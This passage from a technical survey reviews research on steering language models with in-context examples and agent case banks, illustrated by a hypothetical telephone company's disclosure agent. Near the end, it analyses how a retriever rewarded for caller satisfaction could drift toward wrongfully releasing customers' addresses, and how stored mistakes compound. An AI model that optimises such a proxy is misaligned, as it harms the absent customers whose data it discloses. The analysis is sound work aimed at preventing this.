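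Bad exemplars can also mislead a model that reasons. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), four or five exemplars with wrong reasoning or wrong answers made little difference, because the model relied on its prior. With 40 exemplars containing faulty reasoning, accuracy on arithmetic and date problems fell by about half. A trial with only a few exemplars could therefore make a flawed case bank look harmless.

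Correct exemplars need checking too. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tests models as recent as Qwen 3.5 and Gemma-4 with exemplars that the researchers altered but kept correct. It compares the results with those from the original exemplars and from no exemplars, to distinguish altered exemplars that are only less useful from those that do harm. The telephone company could do the same by running its reasoning model on the same requests with the original cases, with reworded cases and with no cases. If the model makes the most correct decisions with no cases, the company should leave the cases out and write the policy as an instruction.

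## Studies with human choices: steering toward a particular person's judgement

To test whether examples in the prompt convey one person's judgement, researchers need a record of many choices by that person. They put some of the choices in the prompt, ask the model to predict the rest, and count how often its predictions match the person's choices. Chat benchmarks can't test this because they measure whether most people would like an answer.

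Suppose the telephone company wants its assistant to decide as its most experienced clerk does. It could put 20 of her decisions in the prompt and test the model on 20 others. If the model matches her on 16, it scores 80%, but it might do as well without the examples, because most clerks would make many of the same decisions. The company therefore needs to test the model both with and without them. It also needs to estimate how much anyone could learn from 20 decisions, because a low score might only mean that the 20 in the prompt contain too little information about her.

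### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons. They used the answers of 132 people who had each decided, for 40 pairs of patients, which patient should get the only available kidney. The descriptions gave each patient's age, number of dependent children and daily drinks before diagnosis. In the strict setting, people had to choose one of the two patients, while the other setting also let them choose to flip a coin.

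The researchers gave eight language models 20 of a person's choices and asked them to predict the other 20 as if they were that person. For each person, they also fitted two simple programs to the 20 choices given to the models. One was a neural network with two small layers, of 32 and 16 units. The other was a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

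| Predictor | Strict, no exemplars | Strict, 20 exemplars | Coin flip allowed, no exemplars | Coin flip allowed, 20 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 56.3 | 57.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 64.2 | 64.1 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 58.5 | 64.2 | 47.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 57.2 | 47.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 53.5 | 51.0 | 40.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.2 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 47.2 |
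| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9 | 61.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| Decision tree, fitted to the 20 choices | – | 76.6 | – | 71.1 |
| Neural network, fitted to the 20 choices | – | 82.4 | – | 76.1 |

On average, the exemplars made almost no difference. Mean accuracy across the eight models went from 58.6% to 58.4% in the strict setting and from 46.5% to 47.8% with coin flips. Guessing would score 50% and 33%, respectively. Each percentage is based on about 2,640 predictions, so chance could easily produce a change of one or two points. Chance is unlikely to explain Gemini-2.5-Pro's gains of 6 and 7 points, or DeepSeek-V3's losses of 6 and 5. Exemplars can evidently help with this task, but even Gemini-2.5-Pro stayed at least 18 points behind the neural network. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

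The neural network's results show that the exemplars contained the information the models needed. The network had no earlier training and no other information about the person, so its correct predictions on the second 20 choices came from what it had learned from the first 20. The language models had the same first 20 choices in their prompts and mostly failed to use them.

Some of that information was probably not personal. Most people favour younger patients and lighter drinkers, and the network could learn this from almost anyone's choices. In a separate test, Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 choices, 30 from each respondent. The training examples described the patients but not the person choosing, so the models could learn only what respondents had in common. Even so, Qwen-3-14B's accuracy on everyone's remaining choices rose from 58% to 77% in the strict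 setting. The two tests divided the data differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the exemplars failed to convey even the common view, let alone how one person differed from it.

Fine-tuning was less successful at reproducing a person's hesitation, meaning the cases where they flipped a coin instead of picking a patient. None of the four models flipped a coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards they often did, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient, and the models did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

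No method could have reached 100%, because people don't always make the same choice twice. Dickerson and colleagues cite earlier studies of kidney dilemmas that documented hesitation and unstable preferences. Suppose a person gives her usual answer with probability p. If she answers the same question twice, her answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the best predictor is right with probability p. If p is 0.9, her two answers agree 82% of the time, and no predictor can be right more than 90% of the time. The telephone company should therefore have its clerk decide some requests twice, a few weeks apart, before it attributes a low score to the model.

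### Overriding a prior

The models may have made little use of the examples because they already had strong tendencies. When Dickerson and colleagues gave people and models 14 fixed dilemmas, 17% of people's answers differed from the most common human answer, while only 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers differed from that model's most common one. In another test, DeepSeek's models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the patients' health and drinking habits, while people sometimes chose the older one if the younger drank heavily and had had cancer. Examples from someone who puts drinking first would have to overcome that tendency.

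In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) argue that examples in a prompt have two different uses. They can elicit an ability the model already has, as when a few translated sentences get a base model to translate the next one. They can also shift the model away from its prior, an effect called in-context steerability. A model predicting one user's preferences can't determine the right answer beforehand, so it has to start with many possibilities and narrow them down using the user's earlier choices.

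The researchers assembled Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, to measure steerability. Many of its tasks consist of one person's answers to a survey or ratings of texts. Others involve random draws from an unknown distribution, or poems in the same form. The researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of three models, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, on these tasks. They tried three prompt layouts with each post-trained model and kept the best result, which should have favoured post-training.

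Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of the 7 gains came from predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, a task close to what post-training optimises. On eight tests of general ability that presented examples in the same way, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The post-trained models could therefore still learn from examples, but had more trouble when the examples called for answers that differed from their usual ones.

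The damage was greater in the models' probabilities than in their top answers. In one task, the models saw up to 21 of a respondent's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and predicted the next. The table gives their accuracy and the typical probability they assigned to the respondent's actual answer (a geometric mean, calculated from the reported loss). It includes the researchers' own method, Spectrum Tuning.

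| Model | Version | Accuracy | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Base | 42.1% | 22% |
| | Post-trained | 40.4% | 2% |
| | Spectrum Tuning | 42.6% | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 41.1% | 18% |
| | Post-trained | 40.6% | 1% |
| | Spectrum Tuning | 44.3% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 41.6% | 21% |
| | Post-trained | 39.4% | 17% |
| | Spectrum Tuning | 41.7% | 24% |

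Post-trained Gemma picked the right answer almost as often as the base model did, but when it was wrong, it usually gave its answer a very high probability. If the telephone company wanted to send uncertain requests to a member of staff, a model that gives "release" a probability of 0.99 when its real accuracy is 40% would send almost none.

Sorensen and colleagues offer three possible explanations without testing them: post-training may create priors too strong for exemplars to override, it may concentrate too much on tasks with a single right answer, or it may fit particular benchmarks too closely. The first is consistent with the log-odds account, in which a stronger prior takes more exemplars to override. The experiments allowed only 1,024 tokens for the description and exemplars, too few to test whether several hundred exemplars would have closed the gap. The models were also small by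 current standards, with 8 to 14 billion weights.

### Spectrum Tuning

Where a base model is available, Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it may be the better choice for predicting a particular user. But companies often keep their base models private, and base models are poor at following instructions. Spectrum Tuning is an attempt to make a base model easier to use without losing its steerability:

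1. Take a task from Spectrum Suite, such as one person's survey answers, and write out a short description of it, followed by many questions and answers in random order.
2. Leave out the description in about a fifth of cases.
3. Train the base model to predict the answers, but not the description or the questions.
4. Go through the data only once, so that the model doesn't memorise it.

When predicting the person's first answer, the model has only the description and the question, so it does best to spread its probability over everything the person might plausibly say. For later answers, it should use the earlier ones to narrow the range. Ordinary fine-tuning usually shows one right answer per prompt, so it doesn't train a model to do this.

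The researchers tested the tuned models on tasks from sources outside the training data. Spectrum Tuning improved on the base models' probabilities in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy rose in 3, fell in 2 and stayed about the same in 10. So the method mostly preserved the base model's ability to pick the right answer and made its confidence more realistic.

The benefit of Spectrum Tuning may come more from the format of its training than from its data about people. The researchers trained one set of models on 3,900 sequences from Spectrum Suite and another on 3,900 sequences of ordinary ability tasks in the same format. They measured average loss on multiple-choice steering tasks, which is lower when the model gives the actual answer more probability. Both sets had a loss 3% above that of full Spectrum Tuning, compared with 19% above for base models without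 this training. Practice at predicting answers from a list of examples seems to help regardless of subject, though the Spectrum Suite data worked better for matching the spread of opinion in a population.

Models with Spectrum Tuning did about as well as base models on general ability, but generally worse than ordinary post-trained models. On open-ended requests, they often ignored instructions such as "answer in five words". A disclosure assistant has to follow instructions, so the telephone company would have to weigh this weakness against better predictions of its clerk's choices.

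### Training toward one side of a value

The models that Sorensen and colleagues compared had gone through long post-training with many aims, so we can't tell from the comparison which part caused the harm. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained models toward one side of a disagreement about values and measured how well the models could still take the other side. They steered the models by describing a principle in the prompt rather than giving examples, so their results are only indirect evidence about steering with examples.

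The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions each. They cover psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. In one question, a person disagrees with a team leader and can either defend their own view or defer to the leader's experience. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 toward each side of each dimension. They reserved all the questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

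At several points during training, they gave the models three kinds of prompt:

- A default prompt asked the question without suggesting a perspective.
- A steering prompt described one side as a principle and told the model to answer accordingly, even against its usual recommendation.
- A recognition prompt described one side and asked which of the two answers expressed it.

With ordinary fine-tuning, the models soon gave the answer they were trained to favour on nearly every default prompt, which the researchers call default collapse. This may be harmless or even intended if prompts can still change the answer. But as training went on, the steering prompts stopped working too. A model trained to favour deference chose it even when told to answer on the principle that everyone may question authority. The same happened on topics missing from the training data, and with two methods of learning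 from preferences.

The mathematics of those preference methods helps to explain the collapse. The developer rewards preferred answers but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. Let Δ be the smallest difference in reward between an answer on the favoured side and one on the other side, and let β be a number that increases as the penalty weakens. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds on the favoured side by at least exp(βΔ). With β at 10 and Δ at 0.5, even odds become at least 148 to 1, a probability of at least 99.3%. So when only a slight majority of raters prefer one side, the trained model can still choose that side almost every time.

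Dierking and colleagues found that most steering failures involved more than very high odds on one answer. They distinguish a model that can identify which answer fits the principle but gives the other one from a model that can no longer identify it. Recognition declined at much the same rate as steerability, and it also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. On only a smaller group of questions did the model recognise the right answer but not give it.

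The researchers then trained the final versions of Llama-3.1 on recognition questions for both sides. These models had scored close to zero on both recognition and steering. After a few updates, both scores passed 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained defaults. A developer might therefore be able to give a model a firm default and still let operators override it.

This does not prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability. As Dierking and colleagues acknowledge, the two kinds of prompt have nearly the same wording, so practice with one may have carried over to the other. It is also unclear whether the models had lost any knowledge. All the training used multiple-choice questions, and a model that has learned to always pick the deferential option may also pick it when the question is about recognition. Two results fit this explanation: the repair took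 very little training, and some models that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weakened this ability too.

The training was also far more one-sided than any commercial model's. The researchers chose this so that they could attribute the loss to a single cause. It is not known whether such training would make exemplars less effective. Davidson and colleagues found that models process instructions and exemplars mostly through different attention heads, so training might weaken the effect of one and not the other. Repeating the experiment with a list of past decisions in place of the principle would test this directly.

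Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent default collapse during training. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training penalises the model when its answers drift from that mix. In two preliminary tests, the penalty moved a model's default answers on one dimension closer to the chosen mix while the model learned to favour one side of a different dimension. The researchers leave testing whether the method also preserves steerability for later work.

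### Grouping human judgements into contexts

In the kidney study, a small program fitted to people's choices made far better predictions than a language model with the same choices in its prompt. An operator could therefore leave the prediction to such a program and use the language model only to read the situation. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, built such a system, COMETH, as an alternative to asking a language model directly.

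They wrote 300 short scenarios about six actions, including euthanasia, stealing and lying to comfort someone. A total of 101 people took part, each judging 50 scenarios by blaming the action, supporting it or staying neutral. COMETH uses their answers as follows:

1. A language model reduces each scenario to its main action, and a program groups scenarios with the same action.
2. Within each action, the program sorts scenarios into moral contexts, which are groups that drew a similar mix of blame, support and neutrality.
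3. A language model lists simple features of the scenarios, such as "armed attacker" or "late at night", and the program learns how strongly each feature points to each context.
4. To predict a judgement, the program uses a scenario's features to choose a context and gives the most common judgement in it.

The sorting in step 2 relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

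divergence = Σ p log (p / q)

Here p is the share of people who gave a judgement in the new scenario, q is the share in an existing context, and the sum runs over the three judgements. The scenario joins the context with the smallest divergence if that divergence is below 0.12. Otherwise it starts a new context. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night. Of the respondents, 58.8% supported the farmer, 23.5% were neutral and 17.6% blamed him. The shares in the closest context were 58.7%, 33.2% and 8.1%. The divergence was about 0.06, so the scenario joined that context. The features in step 3 indicated the same context.

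COMETH matched the majority's judgement in about 60% of scenarios, against about 30% when the same three language models answered directly. This comparison overstates COMETH's advantage, because the direct prompts did no better on average than guessing among the three possible judgements, which would score 33%. Llama-3.1-8B's direct score ranged from 41% to 64% depending on the prompt, so a better prompt might have removed much of the gap. COMETH's clearer advantage is that people can inspect it. In the case of euthanasia, for example, its weights link explicit consent to a context in which most people supported the act.

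COMETH predicts what most people think, so it wouldn't help the telephone company copy one clerk. It also needs survey answers for training, and it works best when the scenarios have similar sentence structures. But the company could divide the work in the same way, using a language model to fill in a short form for each request (whose record it is, whether the caller has proved her identity, whether the file holds written consent) and a decision tree fitted to the clerk's past decisions to predict what the clerk would do. The kidney study suggests that 20 decisions could be enough when three facts describe each option. Real requests would need a longer form and probably more decisions, and the tree still couldn't account for any fact the form left out, such as a son having moved to get away from the mother who is asking for his number.

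## Agent trials: retrieving similar past cases before acting

An agent with a case bank searches its records for similar situations and reads them before it acts. Unlike a decision tree fitted to a clerk's choices, it isn't limited to the facts recorded on a form. Researchers have tried such agents on web research, household chores, database queries and board games, where they can count how often the agent succeeds.

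### From a new request to a decision

The trials differ in detail, but the basic procedure is the same. At the telephone company it would work like this:

1. Describe the present state. The software writes a short text, such as "Landlord's employee asks for customer's previous address, no authorisation on file".
2. Turn the text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An encoder, a small language model trained for this purpose, gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings.
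3. Compare the vector with the stored vector of every past case, and rank the cases by cosine similarity.
4. Put the best few cases in the prompt, each with its decision and outcome.
5. Let the language model decide, and carry out the decision.
6. Store the new situation, decision and outcome as another case.

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

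The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The landlord request is (3, 4), a past request from a letting agent is (4, 3), and a customer's request for her own bill is (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The letting agent's case scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and the customer's scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so the search returns the letting agent's case first. A high score means only that the descriptions are alike, so the old case may still be a poor guide to the new one.

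### Memento's formula

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, express the procedure as a formula:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

Here s is the present situation, M is the case bank, c is a stored case, and a is an action. The chance of retrieving case c is μ, and the chance that the language model takes action a after reading that case is p. The sum over every case in the bank gives π, the overall chance of action a.

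Suppose the bank holds two cases. The search retrieves an accountant's request with probability 0.8, and the model then releases the record with probability 0.9. It retrieves the husband's request with probability 0.2, and the model then releases the record with probability 0.1. The chance of release is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the retrieval probabilities were 0.3 and 0.7, the chance of release would be 0.34, with the same language model and cases.

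A developer can therefore improve an agent by training only the retriever and leaving the language model's weights fixed. Memento's retriever is a small neural network that takes the current situation and a stored case as input and estimates the probability Q that the agent will succeed with that case in its prompt. After each task, the software compares the estimate with the result and adjusts the network's weights.

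Zhou and colleagues use these estimates to derive the best probability of retrieving each case. They reward the retriever for success and for variety in the cases it picks, with a number α that sets how much variety counts. The best probability is proportional to exp(Q/α). If two cases have estimates of 0.70 and 0.42 and α is 0.2, the first is about four times as likely to be retrieved, which gives roughly the 0.8 and 0.2 in the example. With α at 1, the probabilities would be 0.57 and 0.43. The working system is simpler and puts the cases with the highest estimates in the prompt together, without drawing at random.

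### Memento's results

Memento answers research questions with two language models. A planner, GPT-4.1, reads the retrieved cases and divides the question into smaller tasks. An executor then carries out the tasks with a search engine and other tools. Each case contains a past question, its plan and whether the plan worked.

Memento scored 87.88% on the public questions of GAIA, a test of research with tools. This was the best result on the leaderboard in June 2025. The agent went through the questions three times, storing its attempts as it went, and a question counted as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded. With the same two models and a single attempt per question, the score was 70.91%. Memento scored 79.40% on GAIA's separate test questions, with stored cases only from the public questions. None of these figures isolates the benefit of the cases, because the planner and the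 tools also contributed.

Zhou and colleagues measured that benefit on seven collections of factual questions. In one comparison, the score rose from 72.2 without cases to 80.4 with them. Another comparison, over five rounds of learning, found much less:

| Retrieval | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | 78.65% | 84.47% |
| Most similar cases | 79.84% | 84.85% |
| Cases chosen by the trained retriever | 80.46% | 85.44% |

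By the fifth round, retrieving similar cases added 0.4 points to accuracy, and the trained retriever added another 0.6. Accuracy without cases rose by almost 6 points over the same rounds, so most of the improvement must have another cause. A trained retriever could find cases that are informative without being similar, which the Bayesian account favours. In this test, however, it had little advantage over retrieval by similarity.

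The score rose from 72.2 with no cases to 77.9 with one and 78.5 with four, then fell slightly to 78.1 with 32. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lack of further gains to irrelevant cases and recommend a small, carefully chosen set.

### Cases that an agent collects itself

Memento stores failures as well as successes. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, kept only the successes, on the grounds that it is hard to tell which step of a failed attempt was the mistake. They gave an agent based on GPT-4o-mini a few human-written cases and a long list of practice tasks, and added every successful attempt to the bank. They then tested it on new tasks in three environments:

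- ALFWorld is a simulated house that the agent explores through text commands. One task is to find an object, heat it in the microwave and put it somewhere else. The agent practised on 3,500 tasks and had 134 in the test.
- In InterCode-SQL, the agent answers a question by querying a database whose structure it has to discover first. There were 800 practice tasks and 234 test tasks.
- In Wordcraft, the agent combines elements to make a target element, in at most four steps. There were 4,000 practice tasks and 500 test tasks, with different targets.

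The agent searches its bank of past attempts before every step. For the first plan, it looks for attempts with a similar goal. After that, it also compares its plan and current reasoning with those in the bank and averages the cosine similarities. It then takes a short stretch of steps around the closest match from each of the 6 or 10 most similar attempts, so a case about heating an egg could help with opening a cupboard in an unrelated task.

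Simply adding successful attempts to the bank raised the success rate from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, from 75% to 79% on InterCode-SQL and from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft. Most of the gain came from the first quarter of the practice tasks. In Wordcraft, an agent that started with an empty bank instead of the human-written cases had still not caught up after 4,000 tasks.

Sarukkai and colleagues also tried two ways of selecting cases. One runs five agents with separate banks and, each time the number of practice tasks doubles, replaces the worst bank with a copy of the best. The other scores each stored attempt by how often the agent succeeded when it used it:

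quality = Σ (outcome × times retrieved) / Σ (times retrieved)

The sums run over the tasks in which the agent retrieved the attempt, and the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent retrieved an attempt six times in a task that succeeded, twice in one that failed and four times in another that succeeded, the attempt's quality is 10/12, or 0.83. For each practice task, the final bank keeps only the attempt with the highest quality.

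| Cases in the bank | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| With all successful attempts | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| With selection of banks | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| With selection of attempts | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| With both kinds of selection | 93% | 82% | 69% |
| None, after fine-tuning on the cases from the row above | 96% | 79% | 74% |

Selecting attempts was most useful in Wordcraft. An attempt that the agent mostly retrieves for easy tasks will get a high quality score whether or not it helps. But the agent did worse on ALFWorld and Wordcraft when the researchers built banks from the attempts with the lowest scores, so the score at least partly reflects how useful an attempt is. Fine-tuning on the selected attempts did slightly better than retrieval in two environments and slightly worse in the third.

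The larger model GPT-4o, given only the human-written cases, succeeded on 88% of the ALFWorld tasks, about the same as GPT-4o-mini with its own successes. An operator could therefore gain about as much from practice as from a better model, at least with these two. But the experiments took about 2.7 million calls to the model and cost about $3,000, and choosing between five banks requires five times as many calls during practice as keeping one.

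### Balancing good and bad outcomes

If most similar cases ended badly, a search by similarity alone may return only failures, which show the agent what to avoid but not what to do. The agent in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) retrieves eight cases, about half from those with good outcomes and half from the rest. If one group has too few, the search fills the remaining places with the next most similar cases from either group.

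They tested it on tic-tac-toe with GPT-5 nano, a small model, against a program that never makes a mistake, so the best possible result was a draw. Each case records one move, the position it was played in and the final result of the game. The agent played 20 games in which it stored cases, then 50 in which it didn't. It went through this cycle five times, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment ten times.

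| Agent | Games drawn |
|---|---|
| Memento's method, with few changes | 0% |
| Balanced retrieval, no duplicate cases, stricter message format | 81.8% |
| The same, with comments on each move | 82.6% |
| The same, with comments and general rules | 86.8% |

The rise from 0% to 81.8% is weak evidence about the effect of balanced retrieval. The first agent failed mostly because it produced illegal moves or answers that the software couldn't read, and the stricter format fixed that. Rada and Lisý changed the format, removed duplicates and balanced the outcomes at the same time, so the effect of balancing alone is unknown. Balancing could help only if the agent counted draws as good outcomes, since nobody wins against a perfect opponent.

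The comments and rules address a different problem: the agent learns a game's result only at the end, so every move in a lost game is marked as bad, even the sound ones. After each game, the improved agent reviews its moves, judging separately whether each was sound when played and whether it contributed to the result. A sound move in a lost game then appears in later prompts as an example to follow. The agent also uses these judgements to write roughly twenty general rules, which apply to positions it has never seen. With the comments and rules together, it drew 5 percentage points more games than with balanced retrieval alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It also wrote less reasoning per move.

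Rada and Lisý also had the model describe each position in words before the search, hoping that equivalent positions would get similar descriptions. This made the agent worse. The model sometimes described the same position in different ways, and the search missed cases it would have found from the board alone. The telephone company could have the same problem if a model summarised each request freely, and a fixed format for the summary might prevent it.

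The gains may also be limited to weak players. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100 of its games against the perfect opponent when asked directly, with no cases.

### Retrieval, fine-tuning and both together

Sarukkai and colleagues treated retrieval and fine-tuning as alternatives, but Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) combined them in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*. They used ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text environment with tasks from primary-school science, and split the task types in each into easy and hard. They fine-tuned four open models on only the easy types, then tested them on new tasks of both easy and hard types. Each prompt contained two retrieved cases, which were complete and mostly successful attempts by a scripted expert. The table gives the success rates of Ministral 3-8B.

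| Method | ALFWorld, easy | ALFWorld, hard | ScienceWorld, easy | ScienceWorld, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 54.8% | 47.5% | 43.5% | 18.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 98.6% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning, with retrieval added afterwards | 97.3% | 67.2% | 54.1% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning on prompts that contain retrieved cases | 97.3% | 88.5% | 58.8% | 42.2% |

Fine-tuning alone nearly solved the easy ALFWorld tasks but did worse than retrieval on the hard ones. Adding retrieval afterwards helped, and including cases in the training prompts helped much more. The difference was clearest for Gemma 3-4B, which succeeded on 1.6% of hard tasks after ordinary fine-tuning, 3.3% when the researchers then added retrieval, and 73.8% when the training prompts had contained cases. Malu and colleagues' translation experiments also suggest that a model has to train with relevant examples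 to use them well.

The two other models, both versions of Qwen 2.5-7B, scored above 90% on hard ALFWorld tasks with the combined method. On hard ScienceWorld tasks, both reached only 29.7%, and Gemma stayed at about 6% whether or not its training prompts contained cases. The hard tests are small, with 61 tasks in ALFWorld and 64 in ScienceWorld, so Ministral's rise from 28.1% to 42.2% means it solved nine more tasks.

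The comparison favours retrieval in one respect, because the case bank contained expert solutions to other hard tasks, while the fine-tuned models had not been trained on any hard tasks. A company that had such solutions could also fine-tune on them. Retrieval has the advantage when new kinds of request keep arriving and there is no time to retrain the model for each.

Ferraz and colleagues then found that the model trained with cases still did well when the bank held only five solutions for each kind of hard task, or when the solutions came from a larger language model that made more mistakes than the expert. They also had each agent try a task without any cases, then try it again with its own first attempt in the prompt. On ALFWorld, all 61 of Ministral's first attempts had failed, but including them made the second attempts substantially more successful. On ScienceWorld, including the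 first attempt made the results worse. The researchers suspect that the training cases there were less varied.

### Near-repeats and new kinds of task

How much retrieval helps depends heavily on how similar the new task is to the stored ones. Memento's 87.88% on GAIA includes second and third attempts at questions when the bank could already hold an earlier attempt at the same question. Sarukkai and colleagues kept practice and test tasks apart, but their ALFWorld tests use the same six kinds of chore as the practice tasks. The rise from 73% to 89% therefore shows that cases about heating one object help with heating another, but not that they would help with a new kind of chore.

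Memento goes a little further by testing its agent on new collections of questions. The agent gathered cases from four collections and used them on three others with different styles of question, and its scores rose by 4.7 to 9.6 points. But it was still looking up facts on the web, so a plan that worked for one collection could easily suit another.

Ferraz and colleagues tested performance on new kinds of task most directly, by changing which cases were in the bank. The next table gives the success rates of Ministral 3-8B without fine-tuning, again with two cases in the prompt.

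| Cases in the bank | ALFWorld, easy | ALFWorld, hard | ScienceWorld, easy | ScienceWorld, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 0.0% | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Easy tasks only | 47.3% | 11.5% | 43.5% | 12.2% |
| Hard tasks only | 39.7% | 47.0% | 24.1% | 15.4% |
| Both | 53.4% | 48.1% | 44.3% | 21.9% |

On hard ALFWorld tasks, cases from other kinds of task produced less than a quarter of the gain that a full bank did. Hard cases helped considerably with easy tasks, probably because a hard task often contains an easy one. Some of both gains may come from learning how to phrase commands, which would carry over to any task in the same environment. For the telephone company, cases about court orders might help with simple requests for a bill, but cases about bills would prepare the model poorly for a court order.

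Searching again before every step usually helped when the bank contained the right kind of case. When the bank held only easy cases, it mostly lowered success on hard tasks, perhaps because each search replaced the cases that had guided the agent's earlier steps with others that were no more relevant. Training can make an agent less dependent on close matches. On hard ALFWorld tasks, the model fine-tuned with cases in its prompt kept its lead over the other methods even when the bank held only easy cases.

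An operator also needs to know when the bank contains nothing useful. Using their agent's past attempts, Sarukkai and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a task's description whether the agent would succeed. Given one task that the agent completed and one that it failed, the classifier gave the completed task the higher probability of success 77% of the time on InterCode-SQL and 71% on Wordcraft, compared with 50% for guessing on either benchmark. The telephone company could use a similar forecast to send unfamiliar requests to staff.

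### Success and acceptable decisions

Agents in all of these trials are scored only on results. An ALFWorld agent succeeds if the heated egg ends up in the right place, whatever else it did in the house. Sarukkai and colleagues found that some of their agent's successful attempts contained bad decisions and led to failures when the agent reused them. A program can work out whether each move in tic-tac-toe was sound, but no program can work out whether an agent was right to release a customer's address.

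The choice of outcome matters especially when a retriever learns from it. Suppose the telephone company records a call as a success if the caller is satisfied at the end. The landlord's employee is satisfied only if she gets the address. A retriever like Memento's would learn that cases ending in release lead to success, and would retrieve them more often. In the earlier example, a shift of that kind raises the chance of release from 0.34 to 0.74. The company's success rate would go up with no change to the language model or the written policy. The customer whose landlord shows up at her door isn't on the call, and she may complain months later or not at all.

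Rada and Lisý separate a move's soundness from its result, which suggests a remedy. Their agent judges its own moves, but a model that misunderstands the disclosure policy would probably approve its own wrongful releases. Staff could instead review a sample of the stored cases and mark whether each decision followed the policy, given the facts known at the time. The company could then train the retriever on those marks instead of on caller satisfaction.

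## Repeated runs: when an agent's own decisions become its examples

An agent that stores its own decisions can also reuse its mistakes. A search may return a wrong decision for a similar request, the model may repeat it, and the software then stores the repeated mistake as another case. Better retrieval, which helped in most agent trials, also finds old mistakes more reliably.

### One wrongful release over three rounds

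Suppose the telephone company's agent wrongly releases the record in 10% of requests like the landlord's when its bank holds no similar case.

1. The landlord's employee asks for the customer's previous address. The agent releases it, and the software stores the decision.
2. A letting agent asks for a tenant's new address, and the search returns the stored release. If one such case multiplies the odds of release by 3, the probability of another release rises from 10% to 25%. The agent releases this address too, and the software stores a second case.
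3. A debt collector asks for an address, and the search returns both releases. The probability is now 50%. If the agent releases the address again, the next request of this kind starts at 75%.

If the agent had refused in round 2, the stored refusal could have cancelled the stored release and returned the probability to 10%, so two runs that begin with the same mistake can end very differently. The bank is also misleading, because its three releases look like a settled practice even though the first helped cause the other two.

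### Experience following

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) ran three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, through long sequences of tasks. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, another predicts a car's path, and the third identifies attacks from features of network traffic. The agents started with 100 to 180 stored cases each and retrieved one to four for each task.

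Xiong and colleagues measured how similar each task was to the retrieved cases, and how similar the agent's output was to the stored output. For the patient-records agent, they compared questions using cosine similarity and answers using a program that detects plagiarised code. For driving, they scored the similarity of two paths as exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them, so identical paths score 1. As the banks grew, the agents retrieved closer matches and their outputs became more like the stored ones. They call this "experience following".

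The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying. Similar tasks often have similar right answers, and the researchers compared running averages, which can rise together just because the bank is growing. In a better test, they gave the driving agent the same retrieved cases but replaced its own stored paths with the correct ones. Performance improved at once, so errors in the stored paths had been hurting it. When the agent stored every attempt, the gap between the two versions widened as the run went on, which the researchers call error propagation.

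They compared four storage policies. The table gives each agent's success rate, with the final number of stored cases in brackets.

| Policy | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting cases, add none | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add every attempt | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
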